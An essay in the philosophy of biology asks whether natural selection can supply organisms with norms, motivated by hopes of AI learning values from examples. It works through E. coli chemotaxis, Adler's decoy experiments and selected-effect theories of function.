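# Whether natural selection can give an agent a notion of the right thing to do

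## What it would mean for evolution to supply a norm

Living things behave as if some states of the world were good for them and others bad. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to a water hole, and a plant in dry soil sends its roots deeper, but a river in a drought does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses these cases to distinguish organisms from the rest of nature. He explains the difference by natural selection, the change in a population that results when inherited differences affect which organisms survive and reproduce. Philosophers dispute whether selection gave organisms real norms, meaning standards by which their behaviour can succeed or fail, or only produced behaviour that human observers find convenient to describe that way.

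The dispute matters outside biology because some people who study AI hope that a machine can learn right from wrong by example. The alternative is to write the standards down, and nobody knows how to do that in full. Heylighen describes someone buying a product, who may care about its price, safety, reliability, looks, sustainability and, on reflection, many other things, with no fixed rate for trading one against another. People also rely on values they have never noticed. Learning from examples seems to avoid these problems, because someone who behaves well displays her values without having to list them. Heylighen thinks that language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots, already pick up human values this way from their training text. Akira Pyinya builds on a similar hope in a theory called Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI). The opening post of his series on it, *A Brief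 Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence, ACI . 1*, treats past behaviour as the only evidence anyone has about human values. An ACI agent follows *precedents*, which are past events and actions that were cases of doing the right thing.

A record of what people did doesn't show which of their actions were right. Someone has to sort the good cases from the bad, and in much of machine learning people do this by choosing or labelling the data. Natural selection seems to sort without anyone's judgement. If it still gave organisms real norms, a machine might acquire norms from a filtered record in a similar way. If it gave them only habits that happen to survive, examples may contain less about what is right than Pyinya hopes.

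It is also possible that selection did give human beings values, but that some of them are mistaken. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that solving the alignment problem (roughly, getting AI systems to act on the right values) requires an answer to evolutionary debunking arguments. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that discredits them. A machine that learned perfectly from human examples would learn the discredited values along with the rest.

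### Norms and regularities

A regularity is a pattern in what happens, while a norm is a standard that what happens may fail to meet. *Organizational accounts of malfunction* (Barandiaran, 2025) illustrates the difference with a planet whose orbit turns out to be unstable. The planet "does nothing wrong" when it departs from its earlier period. If astronomers had predicted otherwise, the mistake is theirs, and they will correct their prediction. A heart that quivers instead of pumping also obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, just as a healthy one does, but it has failed, and a doctor will try to correct it.

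According to Barandiaran, we talk about biological functions in two ways that we don't talk about orbits. A heart can meet its standard or fail to, and it can do its job better or worse. If failure were impossible, saying that the heart's function is to pump would add nothing to the observation that it pumps.

People can attach a standard to an orbit. In Barandiaran's example, the European Space Agency uses a planet's orbit to direct a spacecraft towards a comet, and the orbit then serves the agency's purpose well or badly. That standard belongs to the agency's project, and the planet would be the same without it. Similarly, a mechanical blood pump has a job because people designed it for one. A heart can fail just as the pump can, but no engineer gave it its job, which makes it the puzzling case. If evolution supplies norms, they must exist without a designer or a user. *The Challenge of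 Normativity* (2025) reports that several schools in cognitive science and philosophy now consider an account of norms in natural terms essential to understanding how living things adapt.

The standard for a heart could simply be what hearts usually do. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defended an account of this kind, on which a trait malfunctions when it departs from the typical functioning of such traits in organisms of the same species, age and sex. This makes norms easy to find, but it may tie them too closely to regularities. If an infection damaged most of the hearts in a species, damaged hearts would become typical and would then seem to count as sound. *Two Kinds of Biological Normativity* (Veit 2023) reports a related complaint from the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, that an average does not determine whether an individual patient is normal.

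Examples of behavior don't by themselves provide normative information, meaning information about what should be done. A complete recording of one heart's beats contains a lot of information about what the heart did, but we can learn from it what the heart should do only if we already know what the beating is for or which beats were good.

### Three senses of having a norm

People mean different things when they say that an agent "has a norm". The least demanding is that *a standard applies to its behaviour*. Hearts and blood pumps have norms in this sense, and *Normativity*, an encyclopedia entry by Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), uses both to illustrate normativity in the broad sense. A heart can fail without anything inside it registering the failure and, on one view, without any observer disapproving. Veit describes a tradition, including the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander,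 that finds objective norms in biology, independent of any human point of view. When a bird flies into a window and dies, something has gone wrong for the bird whether or not anybody sees it.

A stronger claim is that *the agent has an inner state that evaluates its situation*. This state varies with how well or badly things are going and steers what the agent does next. Heylighen gives the example of taste, where the sensation of bitterness makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Such an evaluation need not be conscious. Veit traces the idea of the organism as an evaluator to Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, who held that "life is not indifferent to the conditions in which it is possible". Veit calls such norms subjective, but warns that the word does not imply any felt experience. Veit's distinction does not quite match the one drawn here, because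 Canguilhem credits the living organism as a whole with setting its norms, which leaves open whether a particular state inside it does the evaluating.

An organism's evaluations can be wrong by the standard that applies to it. An animal may drink water containing a calorie-free sweetener because the taste registers as good, yet get no nourishment. It has then failed by the standard of getting nourishment, even though its own evaluation was positive. So a proof that an organism evaluates its surroundings would not show that it does so correctly. Nor would it be enough to prove that some standard applies to the organism, since that would not show that it evaluates anything.

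It also matters where the measure came from. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether an artificial agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether its criteria of success arise from the agent itself or from outside. A thermostat, to take a crude example, compares the room's temperature with a set point and acts on the result, but the householder chooses the set point. Rafiee and Sutton hold that a system trained by supervised learning, which uses labels that people provide, cannot evaluate its own behaviour and gets its criteria from outside. They say the same of language models, arguing that these imitate patterns in human text and cannot evaluate their own output without an external signal. Their claim about language models is debatable, because developers now also train many of these models by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts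 and a reward signal scores the result. Rafiee and Sutton themselves credit reinforcement learning with something closer to evaluation by the agent.

The most demanding sense is that *the agent has a concept of the right thing and treats it as binding*. A hungry guest may leave the last portion because it is somebody else's share and she thinks she ought to leave it, even if every evaluation her appetite supplies favours eating it. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, calls the ability to be moved to do something by the thought that one ought to do it "normative self-government". She believes that non-rational animals lack this ability, and she objects that biologists who find the beginnings of morality in the altruism of other primates pay it too little attention.

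Schmidt and Rakoczy describe in more detail what a binding norm involves. It sets a standard of correctness that outlasts anyone's momentary preferences. It guides agents by giving them reasons, not by physically compelling them, which presupposes that they could have done otherwise, as the guest can take the food but a planet cannot move against gravity. It applies to anyone in equivalent circumstances, including the person who invokes it. It also usually depends on context, so a punch may be fine in a boxing match but wrong in the street. A heart meets none of these conditions, and a taste for sugar does not obviously meet any except perhaps the last.

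### Natural selection, fitness and "ought"

Natural selection requires that organisms differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that those differences affect how many offspring an organism leaves. The *fitness* of a type of organism is its expected reproductive success in a given environment. Suppose that a population holds 1,000 organisms, each of which has a single parent of the same type, reproduces once and then dies. The 990 organisms of the ordinary type leave one offspring each on average. The other 10 carry a variant that makes them slightly better at finding food, and they leave 1.1. The next generation will contain about 990 ordinary organisms and 11 variants, so the variant's share rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. If the two fitnesses stay the same, the ratio of variants to ordinary organisms grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, and the variant makes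 up about 2.6 per cent of the population after 10 generations, 54 per cent after 50 and more than 99 per cent after 100. These are expected values, and the first 10 variants could easily die by accident before any of them bred. In an environment where the extra food was poisonous, the variant would have the lower fitness and its share would shrink.

Calculating fitness does not require the word "good", and "fitter" means only that a type can expect to leave more offspring. Heylighen goes further, writing that because organisms that failed to survive and reproduce have disappeared, we may assume that the remaining ones have evolved an inherent value system aimed at maximising their fitness. This is a plausible hypothesis about why animals have inner evaluations such as taste, but it is less clear whether it also yields a standard that an animal, or anyone else, ought to meet.

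The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. This is-ought gap, as it is now known, is the classic reason to doubt that evolution can supply a norm. The fact that a variant leaves more descendants therefore cannot show by itself that anything ought to behave as the variant does.

"Supply" is ambiguous here. Evolution could supply a norm by causing creatures to have it, or by making it correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* makes a similar distinction between two uses of the word "morality". Scientists use it for something they can observe and explain, such as the human tendency to make moral judgements or feel guilt. Philosophers more often use it for how people ought to live. An account of how the tendency arose may bear on how people ought to live,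 but according to the entry, there is no simple move from one to the other.

The capacity to be guided by judgements about what one ought to do may be an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped its bearers, perhaps by making groups more cohesive. Or it may be a by-product of general intelligence, which selection favoured for other reasons. Neither explanation settles where the content of particular moral judgements comes from. People might reach some of their moral beliefs by reasoning, as they do in physics, even if the capacity is an adaptation. If it is a by-product, old emotional dispositions, such as favouring one's own kin, might still shape what people judge.

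Five views of where norms and values come from answer the question in different ways:

- *Selected effects*: the standard for a trait is the effect that explains why selection kept it, so a heart that cannot pump fails at what hearts were selected to do.
- *Self-maintenance*: norms arise because an organism must keep producing and repairing itself or die, and some things help it to do so while others hinder it.
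- *Evolved stand-ins*: values are inner mechanisms, such as taste and pain, that reject bad options before those options kill the organism.
- *Social practice*: norms in the full sense exist only where people hold themselves and one another to shared standards.
- *Surviving histories*: an agent does the right thing by continuing the kind of past that selection has already let through.

Their supporters can disagree even about a bacterium that swims towards a chemical that its receptors detect but that it cannot use as food.

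## How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, is about 2 micrometres long and swims towards several sugars and amino acids. Biologists call movement guided by chemical concentrations *chemotaxis*. It is a useful test for the five views because biologists understand the mechanism in unusual detail, so philosophers who disagree about whether a swimming cell has a norm probably agree about what happens inside it.

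### Runs and tumbles

The cell swims with several flagella, long helical filaments each turned by a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight *run*. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles*, then sets off in a new direction.

Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce the tracks of single cells that Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published in 1972. One normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres (about ten body lengths) a second. It started a new run every 1.1 seconds on average, although its longest run lasted 3.57 seconds. A mutant incapable of chemotaxis swam for 7.2 seconds in a single run.

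Berg and Brown found that the timing of tumbles was random. In uniform surroundings, a cell had a constant chance per unit of time of ending its run, however long it had been running. The new direction was partly random too. Small turns were more common than large ones, and the shortest tumbles turned the cell by 62 degrees on average, compared with 90 for a completely random heading.

The cell can't steer, and it can't swim straight for long because water molecules knock it about. Berg and Brown calculated that a sphere 2 micrometres across, in the slightly thickened liquid they used, would typically turn about 29 degrees off course in one second. The deviation grows with the square root of time, so after four seconds it would be about 58 degrees.

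### Comparing now with just before

A cell is unlikely to find its way by comparing the concentrations at its front and back, as Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland explained in another 1972 paper that Lecuit reproduces. They considered a shallow gradient that bacteria are known to climb, in which the concentration changes by a factor of about 2.7 over 20 millimetres. In that gradient, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell 2 micrometres long would differ by one part in 10,000. But at a concentration where chemotaxis still occurs, a small volume of liquid near one end of the cell might hold only 60 molecules of the attractant. That number fluctuates from moment to moment by about 8, or 13 per cent, which is more than a thousand times the difference the cell would have to detect.

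Swimming makes the problem easier. A cell that runs straight up the same gradient for 1.5 seconds at 20 micrometres a second covers 30 micrometres, and the concentration around it rises by about 15 parts in 10,000. The cell also keeps moving into fresh liquid, which gives it more molecules to average over.

Macnab and Koshland tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time by changing the concentration of an attractant without creating a gradient in space. They took *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli* that swims in the same way, and very quickly mixed the cells from one uniform concentration into another. A sudden drop in concentration made the cells tumble, and a sudden rise made them swim smoothly, with unusually few tumbles. If the cells had been comparing concentrations at their two ends, they would have behaved as they do in any uniform liquid. Both responses then wore off,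 and the cells went back to their ordinary mixture of runs and tumbles even though the new concentration had not changed.

Biochemists have since worked out how the cell does this. Receptor proteins span the cell's membrane. Attractants bind to the outer end of a receptor, and the inner end controls an enzyme called CheA. CheA is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. It passes phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which drifts through the cell until it reaches a motor. CheY that carries phosphate binds to the motor and makes it more likely to turn clockwise. The more of this CheY there is, the sooner the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so the supply soon falls if CheA slows down.

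Suppose a cell happens to be running up a gradient of aspartate, an amino acid that attracts it. More aspartate binds to the receptors, which makes CheA less active. The level of phosphorylated CheY falls, the motors keep turning counterclockwise, and the run lasts longer than it otherwise would. If the cell were running down the gradient, aspartate would come off the receptors, CheA would become more active, and the run would end sooner.

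With these steps alone, a cell surrounded by plenty of aspartate would keep running whether or not conditions were still improving, because CheA activity would stay low. A slower process prevents this. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the inner part of the receptors, and each tag makes CheA more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags, and it works faster when CheA is active. When aspartate rises, CheA becomes less active, so CheB slows down and tags build up until they cancel the effect of the extra aspartate. When aspartate falls, CheA becomes more active, so CheB speeds up and removes tags until CheA activity returns to its usual level. This explains why the responses in Macnab and Koshland's experiment wore off.

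Methylation also serves as the cell's memory. Binding at the receptors follows the concentration almost immediately, but methylation lags behind, so it reflects the concentration of a few seconds ago. CheA's activity depends on both, and therefore on whether there is more aspartate now than there was just before. The comparison is a chemical balance, and no separate part of the cell compares the two. A much longer memory would be of little use, because after several seconds the cell has usually tumbled or drifted to face another way, and older concentrations have little bearing on whether its present heading is good.

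### From random turns to drift

Longer runs uphill and shorter runs downhill are enough to move a cell up the gradient, even though it never chooses a direction. Imagine a cell that can only go up or down a line and that is equally likely to go either way after each tumble. It swims at 20 micrometres a second, its runs last 1.5 seconds on average when they go up and 1.0 second when they go down, and every tumble takes 0.1 second. On average, one run up and one run down, with a tumble after each, give:

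- distance gained: 20 × 1.5 − 20 × 1.0 = 10 micrometres
- time taken: 1.5 + 0.1 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.7 seconds
- drift: 10 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 3.7 micrometres a second

So the cell climbs at a little under a fifth of its swimming speed. If both kinds of run lasted equally long, the drift would be zero, however fast the cell swam.

Single cells stray a long way from this average. If run lengths vary at random, as Berg and Brown observed, the cells will be an average of about 220 micrometres up the gradient after one minute, but about one in six will be lower than where they started. After ten minutes, that share falls to roughly one in a thousand. We would learn very little about whether a cell was climbing by watching it for a few seconds.

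Computer models give similar results. In *Run-and-tumble chemotaxis using reinforcement learning*, Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee (2025) simulated an agent on a line that compares the concentration one step ago with the concentration two steps ago. The agent receives no penalty for keeping going if the concentration has risen or stayed the same, or for reversing if it has fallen. It eventually spends most of its time near the peaks of concentration. If it starts near the lower of two peaks, however, it may not settle at the higher one unless its learning rate and its rate of random exploration are in the right range. Pramanik and colleagues chose the penalties, whereas a real cell's tendency to tumble after a fall in aspartate comes from the proteins it inherited.

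### Direction without a norm

A bacterium climbing a food gradient looks as if it were trying to get somewhere. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, describes this appearance using two terms from the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. Behaviour is *persistent* if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and *plastic* if it can find that course from many starting points. The bacterium's behaviour is persistent because, if a current carries it away from the food, its runs towards the food will still last longer than its runs away, and it will start to climb again. Its behaviour is plastic because it can begin the climb from almost anywhere in the gradient.

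According to McShea's "field theory", the gradient directs the bacterium. He defines a field as a physical structure that is larger than the thing moving inside it and lasts long enough to guide it. The Earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle back to the beach where it hatched, and the sound of a ship guides a homing torpedo. The machinery inside the turtle, the torpedo or the bacterium is essential, but only the field contains information about where the target is. The field can correct an error because it is present wherever the error takes the bacterium. McShea contrasts this with an imaginary self-driving car that follows a fixed list of turns and takes no signals from outside, so one small error ruins the trip.

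Many engineers would emphasize the internal mechanism instead. The cybernetic theory of the 1940s explained goal-directed behaviour by feedback, in which a sensor detects a deviation and a controller corrects it. On that theory, the important part of a homing torpedo is its electronics, and the important part of a bacterium is presumably the pathway from receptor to motor. McShea agrees with the theory about how a torpedo works, but thinks that its focus on internal parts obscures the sound field that the torpedo follows.

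Field theory explains where goals come from without appealing to the future. A bacterium is guided by a gradient that is already there, not by the food it will reach in ten minutes. McShea, summarising his view on Duke University's page *Teleology*, accepts that natural selection explains the origin of the mechanism, but points out that selection does not direct a bacterium while it is swimming.

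None of this seems to require a norm. Nagel worried that a ball rolling around in a bowl would count as goal-directed, because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts and returns there after a push, so he added a condition to exclude such cases. McShea drops the condition and accepts that the ball is goal-directed to a slight degree. Still, nobody thinks that a ball *ought* to reach the bottom of a bowl, or that it has made a mistake if someone tips it out. McShea does say that a goal-directed process can fail to reach its goal, but failure here need only mean that the process stopped short, not that it violated a standard.

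But field theory doesn't explain why a cell has the receptors it has and not others. McShea notes that the effect of a field depends on what is inside it, so a species with different receptors will not respond to a gradient that *E. coli* climbs. A drop of pond water contains many gradients at once, and which ones a cell will climb depends on its receptors. If there is a norm in chemotaxis, it may have more to do with how the cell came to have its receptors, or with what the cell needs, than with how it moves once it has them.

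### Adler's experiments and the decoy

Until the late 1960s, many biologists believed that a bacterium detects the energy it gets from a chemical. If so, a chemical's attractiveness would automatically match its food value. Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, tested this in experiments he published in 1969, which Lecuit reproduces.

Adler filled a fine glass tube with a solution of the chemical and pushed it into a drop of liquid containing *E. coli*. The chemical leaked out of the open end and formed a gradient. After an hour he removed the tube, washed the outside, spread its contents on a plate and counted the colonies that had grown by the next day. About 3,000 bacteria wandered into a tube that held no attractant, and he subtracted that number from his results.

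Some good foods did not attract the cells. Glucose at its most effective concentration drew 187,000 bacteria into the tube. *E. coli* can also live on glycerol as its only source of carbon and energy, but glycerol drew none above the background. The amino acid serine attracted 194,000. The cells convert serine into pyruvate, which they also use readily, but pyruvate had no effect. If the cells had been detecting energy or the products of digestion, pyruvate should have attracted them too.

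Adler also found that a chemical can attract bacteria without being useful to them as food. Galactose strongly attracted two mutant strains that lacked the three enzymes needed to break it down. One strain had a fault in each of the three genes, and the other had lost the genes entirely. Adler had purified the galactose to remove any glucose that might have attracted the cells instead. Bacteria also swam towards chemicals that resemble an attractant but that they largely cannot metabolise. Other mutants failed to respond to a particular attractant even though they metabolised it normally. He concluded that the cells detect the attractants directly, using receptors that are distinct from metabolic enzymes.

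Later experiments extended this finding to amino acids and provide the case for comparing the five views. Methyl-aspartate is aspartate with an extra methyl group (unrelated to the methyl groups on the receptors). *E. coli* can hardly oxidise it, so it is useless as food, but it attracts the cells. A bacterium in a gradient of methyl-aspartate therefore makes longer runs up the gradient than down it, and ends up where methyl-aspartate is plentiful but there may be nothing to eat.

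The galactose mutants lack working enzymes, so it is natural to say that something is wrong with their digestion, though not with their swimming. But the bacterium in this decoy case is healthy. Its receptors, CheA, CheY and motors all work as they do in a gradient of aspartate, and only the chemical is unusual. On McShea's account, the methyl-aspartate gradient is a field like any other. The cell climbs it persistently and from many starting points, so its behaviour is as goal-directed as it would be if there were food at the top.

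### How well attractants match nutrients

A decoy made by chemists may seem to show very little. If attraction and food value almost always coincide in nature, we might still describe chemotaxis as a way of finding food, even though experimenters can occasionally fool the bacteria. That description would be harder to defend if bacteria were often attracted to substances with no food value, or often not attracted to nutritious ones.

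There is a good deal of evidence that what attracts bacteria coincides with what feeds them. According to *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, a review article, several studies have compared chemicals of the same class and found that the most potent attractants are also the ones that bacteria prefer to consume. Another study found that bacteria began to grow soonest on the most potent attractants. Some bacteria that have acquired the ability to live on industrial pollutants also appear to have evolved chemotaxis towards them, as we would expect if selection favours cells that swim towards whatever they can eat.

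A receptor that responds to useless chemicals can still bind useful ones more tightly. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* describes a receptor in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* that binds many relatives of benzoate. The experimenters tested 15 versions of benzoate with a single chemical group added, only one of which the bacterium could grow on. For each, they measured the dissociation constant, which is the concentration at which the chemical occupies half of the receptors. A lower constant means tighter binding. The usable chemical had a constant of 7.2 micromolar, against an average of 63 for the others, though chemicals that the bacterium could not grow on still attracted it.

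In other cases, attraction matches food value less closely. *Structural basis for ligand recognition by a Cache chemosensory domain* reports tests of a plant pathogen, *Pseudomonas syringae*, with four simple organic acids. All four attracted it, even at the lowest concentration tested, and glycolate drew more than twice as many cells as any of the others. But the pattern of attraction only partly matched the bacterium's ability to use the acids as nutrients. The attraction may still be useful, because bacteria also move towards chemicals that they cannot eat but that may indicate a suitable environment or a host. Measuring food value alone can therefore understate how well attraction matches benefit.

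*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* explains that in another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, attraction depends on metabolism. A decoy that resembles one of its attractants does not attract it if it cannot metabolise the decoy. If an experimenter blocks its metabolism of one attractant, it stops swimming towards that one but still swims towards the others. When another chemical it can use is already present, it stops responding to all the attractants that researchers have studied. Some evidence suggests that chemotaxis can also depend on metabolism in *E. coli*, so the separation that Adler found may not be complete. His result still holds for the decoy methyl-aspartate, which attracts *E. coli* without feeding it.

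Information theory offers another way to describe the difference between a useful gradient and a decoy. In *Semantic Information in MC*, Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to measure only the information about its surroundings that helps a bacterium survive. Their simulated cell starts with a weight of 1, loses 0.05 at each step and gains 0.2 when it lands on a nutrient, so it dies after 20 steps if it finds nothing. They found that how much information the cell can use depends heavily on its environment. The cell senses the nutrients themselves, so it can never meet a decoy. If it could, a decoy gradient might give it just as much information about where the decoy is, but none that would help it survive.

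*E. coli* gets no food from methyl-aspartate, though its receptors usually lead it to things it can eat. It is less clear that a cell climbing the decoy gradient has made a mistake. The cell has failed if it was supposed to find food, but succeeded if it was only supposed to climb towards whatever its aspartate receptors detect. The number of bacteria in the tube is consistent with both descriptions.

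## Norms from what a trait was selected for

Whether the bacterium in the decoy gradient has made a mistake depends on what its swimming is for. Selected-effect theorists hold that a trait's function is the effect that explains why natural selection kept the trait. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, so the heart's function is to pump. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds this idea in papers that Goblot, a French philosopher, wrote at the beginning of the twentieth century, before the current debate.

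### The definition, and how it allows malfunction

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that an organ has the function of doing something if, roughly, the organ is there because it does that thing. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Wright never explains how a fact about what hearts do now could cause a heart to be there now. In her own definition the cause lies in the past, in what earlier hearts did. Neander's definition, which Buller quotes in *Etiological theories*, is also historical and refers explicitly to natural selection. The details vary, but for an ordinary inherited trait the theory comes to roughly this. A trait has the function of producing an effect if:

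1. the organism inherited the trait from ancestors that had it;
2. the trait produced the effect in those ancestors;
3. the effect helped them to survive or reproduce, so that they left more offspring than rivals without the trait;
4. the organism has the trait today partly for that reason.

Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, explains why the definition must require that a trait outcompeted rivals. Without this requirement, every stage of a repeating cycle would have a function. Rain fills the sea, seawater evaporates into clouds, and the clouds produce more rain, so each shower exists partly because of what earlier showers did. But rain has no function under the definition, because it did not spread by outcompeting anything.

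A trait can malfunction because none of these conditions requires it to produce the effect today. A quivering heart descends from hearts that pumped, and it exists partly because they pumped, so pumping is its function even though it can't pump. A thing doesn't get a function just by resembling something useful. As Millikan points out, a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar, but that doesn't make it an oar, even a defective one.

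The theory also avoids the trouble with averages. However common heart disease becomes, diseased hearts still have the function of pumping, because they descend from hearts that pumped. A trait may even fail at its function most of the time. If a bird's mating display attracts a mate one time in twenty, and males that don't display attract none, selection will favour the display even though 95 per cent of displays fail.

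It is less clear how far back in a trait's history we should look. According to *Functions and Populations*, the traditional theory refers to recent selection. This would matter for a fish whose ancestors moved into a dark cave. Sight explains why fish have eyes at all, but if it has not helped this population for thousands of generations, a blind fish there may have nothing wrong with it. There is probably no exact date on which the eyes lost their function.

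### Selection of a trait and selection for an effect

Traits can spread together for different reasons. Suppose a mutation makes some organisms better at finding food and also turns them yellow. Yellow organisms will then spread exactly as fast as good foragers. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose terms Millikan adopts, would say that there was selection *of* yellow organisms but selection *for* finding food.

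The difference is causal, so in principle we could test it by separating the yellow colour from the better foraging. Yellow organisms that foraged no better than ordinary ones would leave no more offspring, while colourless organisms that foraged better would still spread. The yellow colour therefore has no function, even though selection explains why it is now common. The heart's noise is also a by-product, because it did not help our ancestors survive, though doctors now find it useful.

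*E. coli*'s attraction to methyl-aspartate looks like another by-product. Swimming towards methyl-aspartate would not have fed the cell's ancestors even if they had met it. Selection kept receptors that happen to bind methyl-aspartate, but presumably not because they bind it. So the theory rules out saying, in the decoy case, that the cell does its job just by reaching methyl-aspartate. It does not yet settle whether the cell's job is to reach aspartate or to reach food.

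### Bacteria that follow a magnet

Some philosophers use selected effects to explain how anything inside an organism can be about the world. Their theory, *teleosemantics*, holds that what an inner state represents depends on its biological function. L'Hôte (2009) thinks the theory's main advantage is that it can explain misrepresentation. If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. For example, a signal in a frog's brain that fires at both flies and pellets thrown by an experimenter would represent "fly or pellet" and be correct in both cases. But if the signal's function is to indicate flies, it is mistaken when it fires at a pellet.

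A momentary state like this isn't inherited, so it does not meet the four conditions directly. But under Millikan's full definition, a new item can also derive its function from the mechanism that produced it, if that mechanism normally performs its own function by producing items of that kind.

Fred Dretske's 1986 essay *Misrepresentation* used the example of a bacterium. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* describes aquatic bacteria with tiny internal compasses. The Earth's magnetic field lines slope, and a cell that swims along them heads towards the mud. An article in Strange Horizons explains that the compass is a chain of magnetic crystals fixed inside the cell, so the whole cell turns when the chain does. The benefit seems to involve oxygen. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* reports that in the Northern Hemisphere these bacteria respond to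 high oxygen levels by swimming towards magnetic north, which takes them down to water with the levels they prefer.

In Dretske's example, a bar magnet near the surface overpowers the Earth's field and leads the bacteria up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. If selection kept the bacteria's magnetic crystals because they led ancestral cells to water with little oxygen, then a cell's alignment represents the direction of such water. Near the magnet, the alignment misrepresents that direction, even though every part of the cell works properly.

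But the crystals also align the cell with the local magnetic field, and ancestral cells could not have reached the right water without that alignment. If alignment is the function, then the cell performs it perfectly even as it moves toward its death, and only its surroundings are unusual.

In a pond in Falmouth, Massachusetts, researchers from Woods Hole and Iowa State University identified a magnetic bacterium, nicknamed the barbell, that swims towards magnetic south while its neighbours swim north. This suggests that a compass may have helped different lineages in different ways, though it does not refute the usual explanation for the other bacteria. A philosopher who assigns a function to a bacterium's compass is making a guess about its ancestry that could be wrong.

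### What the aspartate receptors are for

In the ancestors of *E. coli*, aspartate bound to the receptors, which made uphill runs longer. The longer runs took the cells to places with more aspartate, which fed them, and well-fed cells divided more often. Each of these effects seems to satisfy the definition. We may judge the decoy case differently depending on whether the circuit's function is to track aspartate, to find food or to raise fitness.

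This is the indeterminacy problem. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* credits Jerry Fodor with raising it in 1990 and lists more than a dozen philosophers who have offered solutions. The distinction between selection of and selection for excludes features that only happened to accompany the useful effect, such as the yellow colour. It doesn't settle whether the trait was selected for binding, climbing or feeding, because these are all steps in one causal chain and the ancestors needed every step.

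One solution is to choose the effect most specific to the trait. Digestive enzymes also help to feed the cell, but only the receptors detect aspartate, so detecting aspartate is their function. This fits how we usually locate faults, as when we blame the enzymes of Adler's galactose mutants and not their receptors. On this view the decoy produces an error, since the receptors respond as if to aspartate when none is there. However, we could choose an even more specific effect, responding to any molecule with the right shape, which also helped the ancestors. Methyl-aspartate has the right shape, so responding to it would then not be an error. Someone who prefers this solution therefore needs a reason to stop at aspartate.

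Another solution starts from the parts of the cell that use the signal. When the level of phosphorylated CheY falls, the motors keep the cell running in the same direction. In the past this helped only if there was something worth reaching, so the signal represents food ahead, and in the decoy gradient it is false. But "food" is too broad. Adler's cells ignored glycerol, which they can live on. If the aspartate receptors had the function of leading the cell to food in general, they would fail whenever they did not respond to glycerol, yet they never led any ancestor to glycerol. At most, their function is to lead the cell to aspartate that it can eat. "Food" may also be too narrow for some bacteria, because an attractant can be useful as a sign of a host.

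Broadening the description to "whatever raised fitness" covers all these benefits, but it also gives every adaptation the same function. If an animal died without offspring, its heart and kidneys would have failed at the same task, and we could not say which was defective.

Millikan herself holds that most traits have a series of functions, each of which helps bring about the next. The circuit can therefore have the functions of lengthening uphill runs and of getting the cell fed. In the decoy gradient it performs the first but not the second. Millikan also allows that something may fail "through no abnormality of its own" when the conditions that supported its ancestors are missing. Here the missing condition is that a substance that fits the receptor is edible. This seems the best account of the function, since it explains how the bacterium can be healthy and still fail.

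It works less well as an account of representation. In the decoy gradient, the signal is true if it means "a molecule of this shape lies ahead" and false if it means "food lies ahead", but a series of functions does not determine which it means. Bergman suggests that we accept this indeterminacy. He compares it to the vagueness of "bald", a word we use without trouble though no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest. He also argues that accepting indeterminacy in some representations does not commit us to accepting it in human beliefs. I see no obstacle to his view in the case of a bacterium, because nothing the cell does depends on telling aspartate from food.

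### A bacterium with no ancestors

If functions depend on history, a thing without a history has no functions. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the standard thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a creature physically identical to a human being. Many people are sure that the creature would have thoughts. Teleosemantics seems to imply that it would not, because none of its inner states has a biological function.

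Millikan accepts the same conclusion about an accidental double of her reader. The double's heart would not have the function of pumping, and the double "falls under no norms". By the same reasoning, a bacterium that came together by accident could swim up a gradient of aspartate, eat and divide, but it would not have succeeded at anything, and climbing a gradient of methyl-aspartate would not be a failure.

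Millikan replies that she is proposing a theoretical definition of "function", like the definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79, not describing what people have in mind when they use the word. People mistook fool's gold for gold, and they would likewise mistake the double's heart for an organ with a purpose. Appearances are usually a reliable guide, because everything as complicated as a heart has in fact had the right kind of history. The same reply answers the complaint that William Harvey discovered the heart's function without having heard of natural selection, since people could also recognise water before they knew its chemistry. Neander (2022), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, first published in 1991, defends the historical theory but thinks Millikan is wrong to defend it by rejecting conceptual analysis.

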